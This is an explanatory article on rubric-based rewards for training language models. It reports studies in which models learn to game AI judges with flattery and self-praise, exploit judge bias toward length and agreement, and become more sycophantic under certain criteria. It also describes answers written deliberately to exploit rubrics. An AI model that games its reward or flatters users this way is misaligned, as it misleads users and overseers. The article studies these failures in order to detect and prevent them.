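*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the use of criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a fixed set of written principles. Many newer methods use a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing the rubric on expert knowledge, giving facts more weight than style, including common mistakes as negative items, and ensuring a judge can check each item by itself.

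In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = (w1s1 + w2s2 + … + wKsK) / (w1 + w2 + … + wK)

Here w is the weight of an item, and s is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the antibiotics rubric gives a weight of 6 to correcting the user, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor and 1 to a friendly tone. A would score 0.1 for friendliness, and B would score 0.9 even if the judge found it cold. Friendliness might decide a paired comparison, but under this rubric it contributes at most a tenth of the reward.

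A developer can also combine criteria with paired comparisons. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the model judged pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests. AI judges are more easily swayed by tone in this format. The criteria discourage flattery and forbid answers that open with a compliment or explain why they are good. The last ban is there because models have learned to add long self-evaluations that mislead the judge.

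Moonshot's developers warn that their criteria, which penalize hedging and reward a single clear recommendation, may favor confident answers. A version of A that dropped the praise but kept its false promise of a quick recovery would satisfy both bans. The model had also learned to judge partly from preference datasets, so any bias in those datasets could still affect its judgments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as true quality plus random noise and a bias toward features such as length and sycophancy. Training can raise such a score by exploiting the bias without improving the answer.

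### The argument for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer more often than which answer is better. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know, and how much accuracy, tone and detail each matter to them. No set of comparisons can capture all of this, so a model learns a simpler substitute, such as agreeing with the user. Naming the wrong capital city, for example, is an error no matter who is asking, and a rater can identify it without weighing anything else. Prohibiting an error also rules out some answers permanently, and Cheng expects that after enough prohibitions, any remaining answer will be roughly acceptable.

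Cheng presents this as a difference in kind, not only as a claim that prohibitions are easier to label. The paper reports no new experiments. It cites a result that penalizing wrong answers in mathematics works about as well as standard reinforcement learning, but a program can check those answers. It also attributes low sycophancy in Claude to Constitutional AI, although Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

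If prohibitions are easier to label reliably, raters should agree more about breaches than about preferences. Sparrow's raters provide a partial test. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1, their agreement was 0.53 on whether conversations broke any specific rule about harm, but only 0.37 on whether the same conversations broke a general rule against harmful statements. In a different set of conversations, their agreement on the best of three answers was 0.44.

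Being specific therefore seems to matter more than being negative. Raters also agreed poorly on some of the subtler rules, such as one against microaggressions (statements that convey bias indirectly). A rule against manipulation would probably be equally hard to apply, because raters can only mark manipulation they recognize, and the most effective kind is hard to recognize. Wen and colleagues' raters, who accepted made-up quotations as evidence, are unlikely to have reported them as manipulative.

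A developer could break the rule into narrower ones, such as rules against inventing sources or promising recovery by a certain day. These would help more when a rater knows A is wrong but likes it anyway than when a rater lacks the time or knowledge to check. They also can't cover tactics nobody has anticipated. When Glaese and colleagues had people test the general rule against harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered. A broad rule may be more useful for discovering new problems than for labeling them consistently.

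Prohibitions also don't guarantee that the answers they allow are good. As Glaese and colleagues point out, a chatbot that always declines to answer is harmless but not very useful. Banning unhelpful refusals would require someone to judge which refusals are unhelpful, and that judgment is again a preference. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and would leave them to preference training. That separation may be hard to maintain, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer also made them less accurate.

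### Twenty values that could encourage agreement

Criteria can also encourage sycophancy directly. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the Meta team that audited human preference data, looked for values that might do so among 3,602 labels from a catalog of values found in real conversations between people and AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The researchers kept 200 values that were both highly rated and frequently used.

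For each value, Claude then considered 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and an appropriate one, and predicted which answer a judge who strongly prioritized that value would prefer. It predicted the sycophantic answer 55% of the time for safety and 90% for empathy and supportiveness. From the 50 highest-ranked values, the researchers chose 20 that differed from one another.

Claude Opus wrote two sets of criteria for each value, one that emphasized it and one that prioritized its opposite. The instructions for the criteria that emphasized the value didn't mention sycophancy. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each set. For every prompt, the copy wrote eight answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each from 1 to 5. Training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

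The training method takes the difference between each answer's score and the average, then divides it by the spread of the eight scores. If all the endorsements get one score and all the corrections another, a one-point gap between them has almost the same effect as a three-point gap. So criteria that only slightly favor agreement can still push a model toward it.

The researchers tested the models after 1,000 training steps, using about 3,300 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The models trained on emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites and 37.89% for one trained with neutral criteria. The emphasized version was more sycophantic for all 20 values. The table gives the five largest gaps.

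| Value | Emphasized criteria reward | Opposite criteria reward | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views without expressing doubt | Challenging the user when warranted | 5.98 |
| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's account | Questioning the user's account | 4.66 |
| Social harmony | Avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors | Correcting errors despite friction | 3.97 |
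| Responsiveness | Doing what the user asks without caveats or unrequested corrections | Adding necessary caveats and context | 3.73 |
| User compliance | Agreeing with the user and never pushing back | Correcting misconceptions | 3.73 |

The wording of the criteria explains the direction of these gaps. Claude Opus defined supportiveness as validating the user's views and told the judge to penalize answers that challenged them, although a supportive friend might well warn someone against taking leftover antibiotics. Under those criteria, A should beat B even if the judge knows that antibiotics don't treat colds. The empathy criteria, which focus on validating the user's feelings, did not produce one of the five largest gaps.

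However, the two sets of criteria differ in more than one phrase, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any particular wording. The opposite criteria often reward accuracy explicitly, which also widens the gap. A closer test would change only one instruction in the supportiveness criteria, replacing the one to validate the user's views with one to acknowledge the user's feelings while correcting errors.

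Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values to produce an effect, so the results don't show how often ordinary criteria cause sycophancy. Their experiment with 20 random values had mixed results. Emphasizing "context-awareness" increased inappropriate agreement, because its criteria reward fitting the content to the user's apparent worldview. Emphasizing "data responsibility" reduced it, because the opposite criteria reward going along with the user's beliefs.

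The average effect was also modest, at about 3 points. The model trained with neutral criteria agreed inappropriately almost as often as the others, so most of the sycophancy in these tests didn't come from the chosen values. All the results come from one small model and one training method. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on human choices, so it can't show whether an AI judge with written criteria produces more or less sycophancy than human raters do.

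### Testing criteria before training

Meta's screening step could be adapted to test finished criteria. The original prompt described how each value might cause sycophancy and stated that one answer in every scenario was more sycophantic. These hints may have encouraged Claude to predict that the value would favor that answer. A developer should instead give the real criteria to the judge that will be used in training and have it score the answers without the hints. The test also needs more than 20 scenarios, because with 20, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two answers.

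Each test should include a user known to be wrong and answers that vary in tone and content separately, such as the warm and plain versions of A and B. The criteria pass this case if both versions of B score higher than both versions of A. The test should also include a user who is right, such as the one with a doctor's prescription for a bacterial infection, and here the agreeing answers should score higher. The supportiveness criteria would probably fail when the user is wrong, while criteria that reward challenging the user could fail when the user is right.

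Test answers that a developer writes in advance may miss weaknesses in the criteria that training would find. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore had a strong model read each set of criteria and write an answer to exploit it. The requests all pressed for a conclusion that the supplied evidence couldn't support, and some rested on a false premise. One demanded a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote the criteria, and one of them gave full marks for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of evidence proved that the drug had no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

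Eleven models wrote criteria for 150 of these tasks. Under their criteria, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8–26% of tasks, depending on the model. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the best model's criteria failed 36% of the time. Criteria based on a checked list of what the evidence did and didn't permit never failed on those tasks. For the antibiotics question, this suggests having a medical expert establish the facts before anyone writes the criteria.

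The failure rates are less certain than they look because an AI model also decided which answers were dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only the setup of that check, the failure rate for one model's criteria on the difficult tasks ranged from 33% to 76%. The test is therefore better for comparing drafts of the criteria under the same conditions than for certifying that a draft is safe. If a developer revises the criteria after a failure, the correct verdicts should stay fixed. *MetaRubric* (2026) does this by collecting reference verdicts from judges who haven't seen the revision and are instructed not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty".

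The developer can then use the criteria that pass in a trial training run. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family. If the gap grows, the model may be learning to score well with the training judge without improving. But two judges whose scores both favor validation could miss the same problem, so the developer should also count how often the model agrees with users known to be wrong. The trial must be long enough for a difference to appear. In Meta's experiment, the gap between emphasized and opposite criteria was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, and it nearly doubled by step 1,000.
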